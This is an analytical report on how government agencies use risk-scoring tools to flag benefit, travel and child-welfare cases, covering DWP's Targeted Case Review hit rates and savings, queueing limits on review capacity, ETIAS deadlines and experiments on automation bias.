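Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* describes a hearing held when the programme was still small. Jonathan Djanogly, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the programme and random sampling were both finding errors in about 30% of claims, and asked why DWP should spend the money "if the result is the same as if you kept it random". Neil Couling, the official in charge, answered that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. This was a prediction, because the AI was still years from being ready and the programme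 was choosing cases with simpler rules.

DWP had planned a better comparison from the start. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review* (2022), a paper for the Universal Credit programme board, 37 trained agents began with randomly selected claims and were due to move on to risky ones in June 2022. DWP would then compare how many claims in each group were incorrect and how much money was involved. Because the same agents would look for the same kinds of error in both groups, this comparison would avoid the problem with the 10p threshold.

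The paper called the first results from random claims "encouraging", but they covered only about 180 claims. If 25% of all claims were wrong, a sample of that size could easily show an error rate anywhere from 19% to 31%. A gap of a few points between random and targeted claims could therefore not have been distinguished from chance.

According to DWP's later equality analysis, targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error, which supports the department's case. If the programme's 20% was the hit rate for targeted claims, and the 12 points refer to the same measure, then random reviews would have found errors in about 8% of claims, and targeting would have cut the number of reviews per error from 12.5 to 5. That would be a good result, but outsiders cannot check either assumption. Agents also review some randomly selected claims to check for new types of error, so DWP could settle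 the question by publishing separate hit rates for targeted and random reviews.

Comparing only hit rates also ignores the size of the errors. On DWP's published figures, finding an incorrect claim saved about £4,800, and this hardly changed over the three years. The 2022 paper gave an average saving of about £4,000 per claim for the random sample. If that means per incorrect claim, as seems likely, targeting found somewhat larger errors, but the difference is too small to show much for a sample of that size.

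The case for targeting is stronger for Universal Credit advances, where DWP tested it with a blind comparison. As with HICO, though, better selection reduces the workload only if the agency chooses to do fewer reviews. DWP did 38 times as many reviews under Targeted Case Review in 2024-25 as in 2022-23.

DWP will face the same choice with the machine-learning model it was trialling in November 2026 to select claims for review. If the model raised the hit rate from 20% to 30%, DWP could find as many incorrect claims as in 2024-25 with about 626,000 reviews, roughly a third fewer. With the same number of reviews, it would find about 277,000 incorrect claims but save no review time. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's top official, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, according to IBTimes UK. The model should be judged against the rules DWP already uses,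 which are harder to beat than random selection.

### The savings claimed for the programme

A DWP spokesperson told IBTimes UK that the reviews had saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. DWP statistics to March 2025 give two lower totals for the same set of reviews, £1.168 billion and £0.581 billion. The £1.7 billion figure is later and probably covers more months, but the spokesperson did not say which method was used to calculate it.

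Both published totals include money that DWP expects not to overpay in future. When agents find an error, DWP multiplies the resulting change in the weekly or monthly payment by the number of weeks or months it assumes the error would have continued. The higher total counts all of this in the month when the agent found the error. The lower total counts each prevented overpayment in the month when DWP would have made it, so some of the savings appear in later years. If DWP overestimates how long errors would have continued, both totals overstate the savings.

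The £1.7 billion is easy to confuse with an identical figure in DWP's annual report for 2024-25, which is the value of a one-quarter fall in the rate of Universal Credit fraud. Targeted Case Review may have contributed to that fall, but so may DWP's other work against fraud.

The National Audit Office put the programme's cost at around £358 million over the three years, which is about £310 per review and £1,470 per incorrect claim found. DWP therefore saved £1.60 for each pound spent if the lower savings total is used, or £3.30 if the higher one is. It had hoped for a return of six to one, with the 2022 board paper describing an investment of £500 million to recover about £3 billion. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's top official, later told MPs that the programme had initially delivered seven to one. He corrected this in writing, saying it "was initially expected to deliver" that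 return.

Even at £1.60, the reviews recovered or prevented more in wrong payments than they cost. But these savings are in benefit spending, and achieving them took the working time of several thousand people at DWP. Savings per review also fell as the programme grew, from about £1,530 in 2022-23 to £980 in 2024-25 on the more generous method.

### Reviewers decide what counts as a hit

A hit rate measures how often reviewers report a problem, and reviewers sometimes miss real errors or report false ones. If reviewers of the 11,800 flags above overlooked 20% of the real errors and wrongly found an error in 5% of the sound claims, they would report 1,680 real errors and 485 false ones. The reported hit rate would be 18.3%, almost the same as the true 17.8%, even though more than a fifth of the reported hits were wrong and reviewers had missed 420 real errors.

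The same mistakes would distort the comparison with random selection much more. Among 5,000 random claims, the reviewers would report about 360 errors, most of them wrongly, giving an apparent base rate of 7.3% when the true rate is 3%. The tool would appear only two and a half times as good as random selection, when it is six times as good. Careless reviewing can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, as well as harming people whose claims were in order.

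DWP warns that its Targeted Case Review figures rely on manual entries by agents and can contain errors, although analysts check them periodically. Its published statistics do not show how often agents reach the wrong conclusion. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, reports interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. The interviews can show how the process works for claimants, but not how often agents are wrong.

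The hit rate also depends on what reviewers look for. In 2021, Couling told MPs that DWP had gone back to claims from the pandemic and applied three of the checks it had suspended, according to rightsnet (2021), a website for welfare advisers. DWP found something wrong in 11% of cases. A full review covers many more possible errors and would probably have found problems in more cases.

In Targeted Case Review, a hit can be an underpayment or an overpayment. DWP says the reviews "are not fraud investigations" and are not designed to detect attempts to deceive. The 21% is therefore not a rate of fraud. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, cites the same percentage because it worries about the stress for the other 79%, whose claims turn out to be correct.

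A hit rate can also go unpublished because of how a department defines a referral. In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion it had upheld. DWP's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures on referrals and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". DWP evidently does not count the advances model's flags as direct referrals for investigation, so the reply can be accurate even though it leaves out the flags Spencer probably had in mind.

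Spencer also asked for the results by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. Breaking down the hit rate shows which groups receive the false flags. Suppose two groups have the same 3% base rate and the tool catches 70% of the errors in each, but it flags 10% of sound claims in one group and 20% in the other. The hit rate would be 17.8% in the first group and 9.8% in the second, and someone with a sound claim would be twice as likely to face a review in the second group as in the first.

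DWP makes a comparison of this kind for advances, but it could cover only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law. It has dates of birth for everyone who claims, but relies on an optional questionnaire for the other characteristics. DWP requires usable answers from at least 70% of the people flagged before it does the analysis, and fewer than that had given one.

### Errors among the cases nobody flagged

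An agency that checks only flagged cases sees the tool's false flags but not the errors it misses. In the invented example, the 88,200 unflagged claims contain 900 errors, or about 1%. If the agency reviewed 1,000 of these claims at random, it would spend 1,500 hours and expect to find about ten errors.

Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the agency could conclude only that the tool had missed between about 420 and 1,600 errors, and so caught between 56% and 83% of all errors. Narrowing that range would take several thousand more hours of reviewing claims that are nearly all correct, so an agency with a backlog might understandably skip this work. But an agency that never checks unflagged claims will not notice a new type of error that its tool cannot detect, and retraining the model on the reviewers' results will not help it detect such errors.

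In a letter to MPs, DWP estimated that fraud in advances was between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25. It has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the amount precisely, according to a summary of the letter by Beyond the Vote (2026). The control group used to test the model could in principle help measure it, but DWP has not said how large the group is.

The model prevented £4.4 million of overpayments, or roughly £1.5 million a year. If the true level of fraud was near £60 million, the model stopped about £1 for every £40 that got through. If it was near zero, there was little left to catch. DWP argues that its controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraudulent claims than the model's direct savings suggest. That may well be right, because people who expect a check may not attempt fraud, but the number of flags and the hit rate don't measure this deterrent effect.

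## Review capacity, queues and missed deadlines

A team can have enough reviewers for its average workload and still miss deadlines, because flags arrive unevenly and some reviews take far longer than others. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday cannot start on the flags that will arrive on Tuesday. When utilisation is close to one, meaning that flags take up nearly all the review hours, the office has little time to catch up after a busy day.

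### Why delays grow so fast near full capacity

Suppose a team can complete an average of 20 reviews a day and has three working days to finish each one. The simplest queueing model treats the whole team as a single reviewer, or "server", who takes flags in the order they arrive. Flags arrive at random, and review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Let λ be the number of flags a day, μ the number of reviews the team can complete in a day, and D the time limit in days. As long as μ is greater than λ:

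Average time to completion = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) days

Share completed late = e^(−(μ − λ) × D)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the time to completion includes both the wait and the review itself.

| Flags a day | Utilisation | Average time to completion | Average number of open flags | Completed late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.2 days | 3 | Almost none |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.5 days | 9 | 0.25% |
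| 19 | 0.95 | 1 day | 19 | 5% |
| 19.5 | 0.975 | 2 days | 39 | 22% |
| 19.8 | 0.99 | 5 days | 99 | 55% |
| 20 or more | 1 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in the end |

A slightly lower threshold could easily raise the number of flags from 18 to 19.5 a day. That adds only 8% to the work, but it quadruples the average time to completion and makes the share of reviews completed late about 90 times as large. Spare capacity falls from two reviews a day to half a review, so the team needs 20 days instead of five to clear a backlog of ten flags. With 20 flags a day, the team has just enough capacity on average but can never reliably work off a backlog.

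The average number of open flags equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open (Little's law). With 19.5 flags arriving a day and each staying open for two days on average, an average of 39 are open at a time. The law applies to almost any queue that isn't growing indefinitely, regardless of the number of reviewers or the order in which they take cases.

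Outsiders can also use Little's law to check an agency's claims about speed. ACC's HICO tool flagged between 80 and 105 claims a week after June 2026. If each flag had stayed open for the full 72 hours that ACC allowed during the trial, ACC would have had 34 to 45 flags open on average. A much larger number would mean the average review took longer than 72 hours.

Real teams have several reviewers working at once, but this changes the result only slightly. With five reviewers who each complete four reviews a day, about 0.4% of cases would be late at 18 flags a day and 24% at 19.5. A more serious simplification is that the formulas give long-run averages for an office where staffing and the rate of new flags never change.

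### Staffing for a deadline

The formula for the late share can also tell an agency how much spare capacity it needs:

Spare reviews per day = ln(1 ÷ acceptable late share) ÷ D

To keep the late share to 1% with a three-day limit, a team needs capacity for 1.5 spare reviews a day. This is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by three. A team with 18 flags a day would therefore need capacity for 19.5 reviews a day, or 22.6 if the limit were one day.

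Review capacity is the number of reviews a team can complete on an ordinary working day, after allowing for leave, sickness and training. If each reviewer completes four reviews a day, five people at work can complete 20. But if staff are away for 20% of working days, a team of five completes only 16 a day on average. If 18 flags arrive each day, the backlog grows by two a day, even though the team could keep up if everyone were at work. To have five reviewers at work on average, the agency would have to employ the equivalent of 6.25 full-time reviewers.

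The timing of absences matters too. If one of the five reviewers at work is away for a week without cover, then at 18 flags a day the backlog grows by ten and takes the team another five working days to clear. At 19.5 flags a day, it grows by 17.5 and takes 35 working days, or seven weeks, to clear. Someone would probably take leave again before then.

Uneven arrivals can cause missed deadlines even when utilisation is comfortable. If the tool runs once a week and produces 90 flags on Monday morning, the weekly average is still 18 a day and utilisation is still 0.90. But the team completes only 60 reviews by the end of Wednesday, so the other 30 miss the three-day deadline. To finish all 90 in time, it would need capacity for 30 reviews a day instead of 20.

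A limit set in hours can leave little working time if it includes weekends. With a 72-hour limit, a flag raised at the close of business on Friday expires at the close of business on Monday, so an office that closes at weekends has one working day to review it. In the simple model, at 18 flags a day, 14% of reviews are late if each has a one-day limit, compared with 0.25% if each has three days.

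### Meeting the deadline without more reviewers

An agency short of reviewers can meet a deadline by putting flagged cases ahead of other work, as ACC did in its trial, but the other cases then wait longer.

Suppose the team that can complete 20 cases a day used to receive 13 ordinary cases a day. A selecting tool now adds five flags a day, which take as long on average as ordinary cases. The table shows the average wait before anyone opens a case, using the same model and an eight-hour day. Reviewers always finish one case before starting another.

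| Order of work | Wait for a flagged case | Wait for an ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool: 13 ordinary cases | – | 45 minutes |
| With five flags added, in order of arrival | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| With five flags added, flags first | 30 minutes | 4.8 hours |

Reviewing flagged cases first shifts waiting time from flagged cases to ordinary ones but leaves the average wait for all 18 cases at 3.6 hours. Most of the increase for ordinary cases comes from the extra work, and the priority rule adds another 1.2 hours. If 12 of the 18 cases were flagged, the ordinary ones would wait nine hours. With either mix, an agency that publishes only the share of flags reviewed on time would report an excellent result.

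The team can also meet the deadline by spending less time on each review. Cutting nine minutes from a 90-minute review raises the team's capacity from 20 reviews a day to about 22. At 19.5 flags a day, the share of reviews finished late would fall from 22% to 0.03%. Managers who can neither hire staff nor limit the number of flags therefore have a strong reason to ask for slightly shorter reviews.

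Some of those nine minutes may have been wasted, for example on searching several systems for a document. But reviewers could also save time by skipping an attachment or not phoning the claimant, which may make their decisions less accurate. The on-time rate would improve equally either way, so the agency would also need to check a sample of completed reviews for accuracy.

### When errors come back as work

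*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose cases can come back after review. The team handles each case either manually or with AI help. When the team uses AI, it quickly gets a draft or recommendation, which a reviewer checks. Errors the reviewer misses return to the team later as rework. The model suits tools that sort or draft, because it compares using them with handling the same case by hand.

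Bartolucci and Vivo calculate waiting times with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory:

Average wait before work starts = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average handling time

Here ρ is utilisation, and ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) is the effect of congestion, which equals 1 at a utilisation of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 39 at 0.975. How much handling times vary is measured by c², which is their variance divided by the square of their average. In the simple model above, c² is 1. If every review took the same time, c² would be 0 and the average wait would be half as long.

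Variation in handling time matters because a long case delays everyone behind it in the queue. A tool that shortens most cases but makes a few much longer can therefore reduce the average handling time and still lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge".

In one numerical example, manual handling takes an hour on average and varies little, with a squared coefficient of variation (c²) of 0.10. With AI help, a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each case, but 15% of cases return and need about 2 hours 20 minutes of further work on average. The average handling time falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises to 1.25. If a new case arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before work starts rises from 33 minutes to 42.

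AI help shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive per hour. Above that rate, a team working without AI is so close to full capacity that the shorter average time per case outweighs the greater variation in those times. At 0.9 cases an hour, AI help cuts the average wait from about five hours to three. An agency with a severe backlog could therefore benefit from a tool that would lengthen waits in a less busy office.

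The effect is small in this example, however. With one case arriving every two hours, each case waits nine minutes longer on average but takes nine minutes less to handle, so the total time per case barely changes. On the same assumptions, AI help adds at most about a minute to the total, whatever the arrival rate. The delay would be greater if the tool saved less time on average or the rare corrections took much longer.

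### How much rework a tool can afford

An overloaded team needs a tool to reduce the total work, whatever happens to the variation. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI help does this only if:

Review time + (share of cases returning × rework time per returned case) < manual handling time

Suppose handling a case manually takes 60 minutes, reviewing the tool's output takes 25, and each returned case takes another 150. The tool saves 35 minutes per case at first, so it reduces total work only if fewer than about 23% of cases return (35 ÷ 150).

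Even that may not be enough to stop a backlog from growing. The table applies these numbers to an office that each week has 40 hours of staff time and receives 50 new cases, all of which go through the tool. Without the tool, those cases would take 50 hours.

| Share of cases returning | Average time per case | Hours needed for 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 20.8 |
| 10% | 40 minutes | 33.3 |
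| 15% | 47.5 minutes | 39.6 |
| 20% | 55 minutes | 45.8 |
| 30% | 70 minutes | 58.3 |

When 20% of cases return, the tool saves the office more than four hours a week, but the backlog still grows because the work takes 45.8 hours and the office has only 40. To fit the work into 40 hours, the office would have to keep the share of cases that return below about 15% and use the tool widely. If 10% of the cases handled with the tool return, the office must put more than 60% of all cases through it to get below 40 hours.

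A tool that selects cases for extra review cannot meet this condition, because the manual handling time it replaces is zero.

Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that the calculation fails if an agency counts only its own team's work. If an appeals body or the claimant has to correct the errors, or if the corrections fall in a later reporting year, the agency may record 25 minutes per case even when a third of its decisions are wrong.

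### Why a busy team checks less

In the calculations above, reviewers spend a fixed amount of time checking each case. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how much checking would be best if reviewers could spend more time on outputs that look risky. An extra minute on one case may catch an error, but it also delays every case behind it in the queue. They find that a reviewer should check an output only if:

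Perceived risk of an error > θ ÷ (κ × K)

Here θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other cases. K is the cost of an undetected error, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk of missing an error. A longer queue raises θ, so reviewers let riskier outputs through unchecked.

In one modeled example, the share of AI outputs that look risky rises, with the other inputs held fixed. Risky outputs need more checking, so the queue grows and reviewers' time becomes more valuable. The level of risk above which an output is worth checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers also spend less time on the outputs they still check. If the model's unit of time is an hour, the best review time for an output with a 50% perceived risk of error falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

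In this model, perfectly rational reviewers check less under pressure, a behavior researchers often attribute to complacency. Telling them to be more careful would therefore not help unless the agency also gave them more time. If the law required them to review every case, they could still open a low-risk file and approve it within a minute.

The result is rational only for the losses included in the calculation. K can include harm to the person affected, but an agency might count only what it spends on correcting a mistake. From the claimant's point of view, it would then check too little. In fraud work, people might also learn which kinds of cases get little scrutiny and make their claims look similar. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest randomising some checks to make this harder.

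Bartolucci and Vivo have not tested the model on data from a workplace, and it simplifies how agencies work. It counts rework as if the team did it immediately after the review, whereas an appeal may arrive months later. It has only one pool of staff, while ACC's case managers pass some claims on to clinical advisors, who could have a backlog even if the case managers had none. The model keeps the number of incoming cases fixed, but people who wait too long may telephone or apply again, which creates more work.

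An agency could still use the model to decide what to record. For each case, the agency would need to record how long staff spent on the first review and on any later corrections, including those by other teams. Rare cases that take many hours would be the hardest to capture, because a short pilot might contain only one or two.

### Evidence from child-protection investigations

*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, a working paper with authors' names withheld for peer review, studies a child-welfare agency in a county in the north-eastern United States between 2017 and 2022. The paper doesn't name the county, but it cites documentation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as the agency's own.

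When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a tool scores the report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. A call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. If they do, a caseworker, who cannot see the score, has 60 days to complete the investigation.

Investigations took longer when the agency had more of them open. Across 21,794 investigations, a 10% heavier load went with investigations lasting about 0.8% longer, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. The link was clearer in agency-wide averages, where the same increase in load went with investigations lasting about 1.7% longer.

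On the busiest day in the data, the agency had 1,468 investigations open, 40% more than the average of 1,047. By the estimates above, investigations would have taken only 3% to 6% longer at that load. Waits would rise much more steeply in a simple queue near full capacity. Caseworkers may keep the increase small by doing less on each investigation when they are busy, and the 60-day limit gives them a reason to do so.

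The study also cannot show that the heavier load caused the delays. By Little's law, the number of open investigations depends partly on how long each one lasts. If investigations took longer for another reason, such as more complicated family situations, the agency would have more open at once even if workload had no effect on speed. The researchers describe the relationship as a correlation and were still working on methods to identify its cause.

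They also found that supervisors approved fewer investigations when the agency was busy. The agency had an average of 1,898 open child-welfare cases, and 100 more were associated with about 24% lower odds of an investigation, holding other recorded factors constant. This resembles the behaviour that Bartolucci and Vivo predict, although their model is about checking an AI's work and the screeners were deciding which reports to investigate.

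The researchers consider this a strength of human judgement, because the tool's score takes no account of how many caseworkers are free. They have a point, because an agency that accepts every report may investigate all of them late. But the same report was less likely to lead to an investigation in a busy week. The researchers did not compare how many children the agency failed to protect in busy and quiet periods, so they cannot show that screeners turned away the right reports.

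### Fewer reviews or worse reviews

A heavy workload can lead staff to review fewer cases or to judge each one less well. Arslan (2026) measured these two effects separately in a simulation, published in August as *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*. Language models decided which patients should receive hospital beds after an invented disaster. Each patient had a twin with the same medical needs who differed in one characteristic, such as nationality or religion. Arslan counted a result as biased if the twins received different outcomes. Other language models then audited the decisions.

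The auditors reviewed every biased outcome when they had practically unlimited capacity, but only 65.6% when they could complete just one review in each round of the simulation. The limit did not measurably change how well they judged the outcomes they reviewed. They caught the bias in 81.6% of these cases with unlimited capacity and 85.7% with the limit. The share of all biased outcomes that nobody noticed rose from 18.4% to 43.8%.

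Arslan then had the overloaded auditors start with the decisions that looked riskiest. They reviewed 91.7% of the biased outcomes with no extra capacity. They also caught more of the bias overall, 79.2% compared with 56.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The finding that judgement did not suffer is weak evidence about officials, because the auditors were copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. They did not get tired, and the restriction limited the number of reviews without shortening the time for each. The sample was also small, since Arslan's percentages imply only about 32 biased outcomes under the heavy workload. The auditors reviewed 21 of these, so the study could have missed even a substantial decline in judgement.

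The fall in coverage is more relevant to government offices because it would happen with any reviewers who could not keep up. An agency's completed reviews may all be as good as before while errors accumulate in unopened cases. An agency that publishes the accuracy of its completed reviews should therefore also publish how many flags remain unreviewed.

### A legal deadline: the EU's travel authorisation

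The law can also set deadlines for human review, as it does for ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. Applicants will complete an online form, and the system will compare their data with several databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. A match is called a "hit" and serves as a flag. After a confirmed hit, an official in one of the participating countries must process the application manually.

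*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires a decision within 96 hours of a valid application. Officials must refuse the application after some kinds of hit, and assess the risk themselves after others. They must never make an automatic decision based on a hit on a risk indicator.

ETIAS has no record of meeting these deadlines yet, because the EU has repeatedly postponed its launch. The most recent target was the last quarter of 2026. In August, Donmez (2026), in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, attributed the uncertainty partly to technical difficulties and long queues with the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a 2027 launch in a letter to member states before their October summit, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova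 pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. The Commission said it would set the date once all the necessary conditions were met. ETIAS was still not operating in early December, according to Prompt Media's *UE pregătește pașaportul digital* (2026). Poland expects it to start between April and June 2027, according to a newspaper report cited in Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*.

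Several offices will share the 96 hours. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, must first verify every hit within 12 hours, according to a Frontex job notice on jobfind.gr. If another country supplied the data behind the hit, its officials have 60 hours to give an opinion. If both offices use all their time, one after the other, the country responsible for the application has 24 hours left. Its officials can work on the file while they wait for the opinion, but they must refuse the application if the opinion is negative.

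The deadlines are counted in hours, including those at weekends. An application submitted at 6 pm on Friday requires a decision by 6 pm on Tuesday, which leaves a national office that closes at weekends only two working days. The Central Unit will operate around the clock and has more than 200 staff, according to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES*. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post continuously takes about four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five if staff are absent 20% of the time. If all 200 worked shifts, about 38 would be on duty at any time. Fewer would be checking applications, because some staff will support travellers and transport companies.

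Under the regulation, if another country or Europol, the EU's police agency, does not reply within 60 hours, its silence counts as a positive opinion. This prevents one slow office from holding up the traveller, but it also lets an overloaded office clear its queue by not replying. Every application could then receive a decision on time even if some consultations never happened. To detect this, the EU would need to count the opinions that were positive only because nobody replied.

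Officials can also gain time by asking for more information. The applicant then has ten days to respond, and officials have another 96 hours after receiving the answer, so a decision can take 14 days from the request without anyone missing a deadline. In exceptional cases, officials can also invite the applicant to an interview, which must take place within ten days of the invitation. They must then decide within 48 hours of the interview. Officials may request only information they need for the assessment, but an office with a backlog would have a reason to interpret that limit loosely.

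The workload will depend mainly on how many applications produce hits. In *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) expects the system to approve about 97% of applications automatically and staff to review the other 3%, or about 30,000 per million. If the automatic approval rate fell to 96%, staff would have a third more reviews to do.

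The EU regulation provides for a tool to anticipate this risk. Europol and member states can use it to estimate how new watchlist entries would affect the share of applications that need manual processing. Suppose the offices together had capacity for 33,000 reviews per million applications. At a manual share of 3%, their utilisation would be about 0.91. New entries that raised the share to 3.3% would use up the remaining capacity.

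## How reviewers judge flagged cases

An office with enough staff to review every flagged case on time can still make bad decisions. Officials often open a file only because it was flagged, so they start with a suspicion they would not have about an ordinary claim. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how people use such prompts, first with simulated aircraft instruments and later with risk scores in courts and child protection. In some studies people copied the tool's mistakes, while in others experienced staff made sensible decisions despite them.

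### Following a tool too closely or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a tool's wrong output despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the tool gave no warning of it.

Suppose a tool flags a benefit claim for undeclared savings. The reviewer makes a commission error if they stop the payment even though a bank statement in the file shows that the savings were below the limit. They make an omission error if they check the savings correctly but don't notice that the rent is wrong. Officials who handle every case can also make omission errors on unflagged claims if they take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

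People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this algorithm aversion as a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have found it mostly in forecasting, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a machine. Checking a benefit claim is usually closer to diagnosis, because an official can establish facts such as a claimant's income or rent.

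But tools that select claims for review also produce many false flags, which could make reviewers dismissive. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, only 17.8% of the flags were correct. At that rate, about one in seven runs of ten flags would contain no real error, and after such a run a reviewer might expect the next claim to have no error either.

### Pressure to agree, and sometimes to dismiss

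Reviewers have the most reason to agree with a tool that is nearly always right. If 99% of its outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. Someone who checks 40 outputs a day would see a wrong one only every two or three days, and after weeks of confirming correct outputs might read each file less closely. The reviewer may never hear about a missed error, because any correction could happen months later in another office.

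Time limits could have a similar effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely more on decision aids under time pressure and in complex tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model also predicts less checking when the queue is long.

Production targets can make it impossible to reject every false flag, especially if reviewers have to justify each rejection. Suppose agreeing with a flag takes ten minutes, while rejecting one takes 30 because the reviewer must write down reasons and get a supervisor's approval. With a target of 40 cases in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has time to reject only four. If eight of the 40 flags are false, rejecting them all would stretch the day to nine hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer who always met the target could reject at most 10% of flags, which managers might take as a sign that the tool is 90% accurate.

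In other offices, agreeing with a flag takes more work than disagreeing. An agent in DWP's Targeted Case Review who finds an error has to arrange a correction, but one who finds nothing can close the case, so agents who are short of time have a reason to overlook errors. A case manager at ACC who agrees with a flag has to refer the claim to a clinical advisor, although the referral also passes the difficult judgement to someone else. An agency needs to know how long each outcome takes reviewers before it can predict whether a target will push them towards agreeing or disagreeing.

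### Experiments with decision aids and risk scores

In a much-cited 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half flew with a computer aid and half had only the instruments. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable, so students with the aid could always check it against them. Those students still did worse at monitoring than the students without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted the instruments and their training.

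The students were not pilots, and no lives were at risk in the simulator. But they had the correct readings in front of them, so a lack of information cannot explain their mistakes.

An aid that is usually right can still improve results overall. In an experiment described in *Automation*, a study of computer decision aids, people with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, compared with 83.68% for people without one. The aid was 88% reliable, so participants could have done almost as well by copying it every time, and their own judgement seems to have added very little.

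Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In experiments on evaluating teachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to follow predictions of poor performance, from either source, for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An agency's overall override rate could therefore be normal even if its reviewers accepted doubtful flags more readily for some groups.

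Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested a risk score like those American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of being arrested or missing a court date if released. Green and Chen randomly assigned 304 participants to see the risk score as well and 250 to work without it.

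Green and Chen scored each estimate with this formula:

Score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50% scores 0.75 for either outcome.

| Who made the estimate | Average score | Compliant defendants rated likely to break the terms |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
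| People who saw the tool's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants made more accurate estimates with the tool than without it, but the tool was more accurate on its own. Adding the tool would therefore help a court that had relied on unaided judgement, while a court that had acted on the score alone would lose accuracy by adding a person like these participants.

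None of the three did very well. About 30% of defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If the same was true of the profiles in the experiment, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the people who saw the tool's estimate.

Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, and people who were more confident in their own estimates did worse. Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by dividing the change in participants' average estimate by the gap between the tool's estimate and the unaided one, which gave 0.61. At that level, if people on their own would say 30% and the tool estimated 50%, people who saw the tool's estimate would say about 42%.

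When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Human review can therefore add unfairness that was not in the score, though agencies often present such review as protection against unfair tools.

The participants had little chance of improving on the tool, because the profiles contained only the five facts it used plus race and gender. Half finished the whole task, including the tutorial and surveys, in 12 minutes or less. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that such results may not apply to real high-stakes decisions, because the participants are not experts and only make predictions. A judge also has to decide what to do about the risk.

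Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found in an experiment with 2,140 laypeople that risk scores changed how participants weighed risk in their decisions. People who see a risk score may give less weight to other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty. A reviewer could therefore estimate the risk more accurately and still make a worse decision.

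### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline began using a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20. If the tool scored the risk that a child would be removed from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Call screeners then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

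For a time, the software wrongly read some entries in families' records as zero. Most of the scores it displayed were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports, excluding cases in which the screeners had no choice.

Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the label on the recalculated score and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they were partly able to tell right labels from wrong ones.

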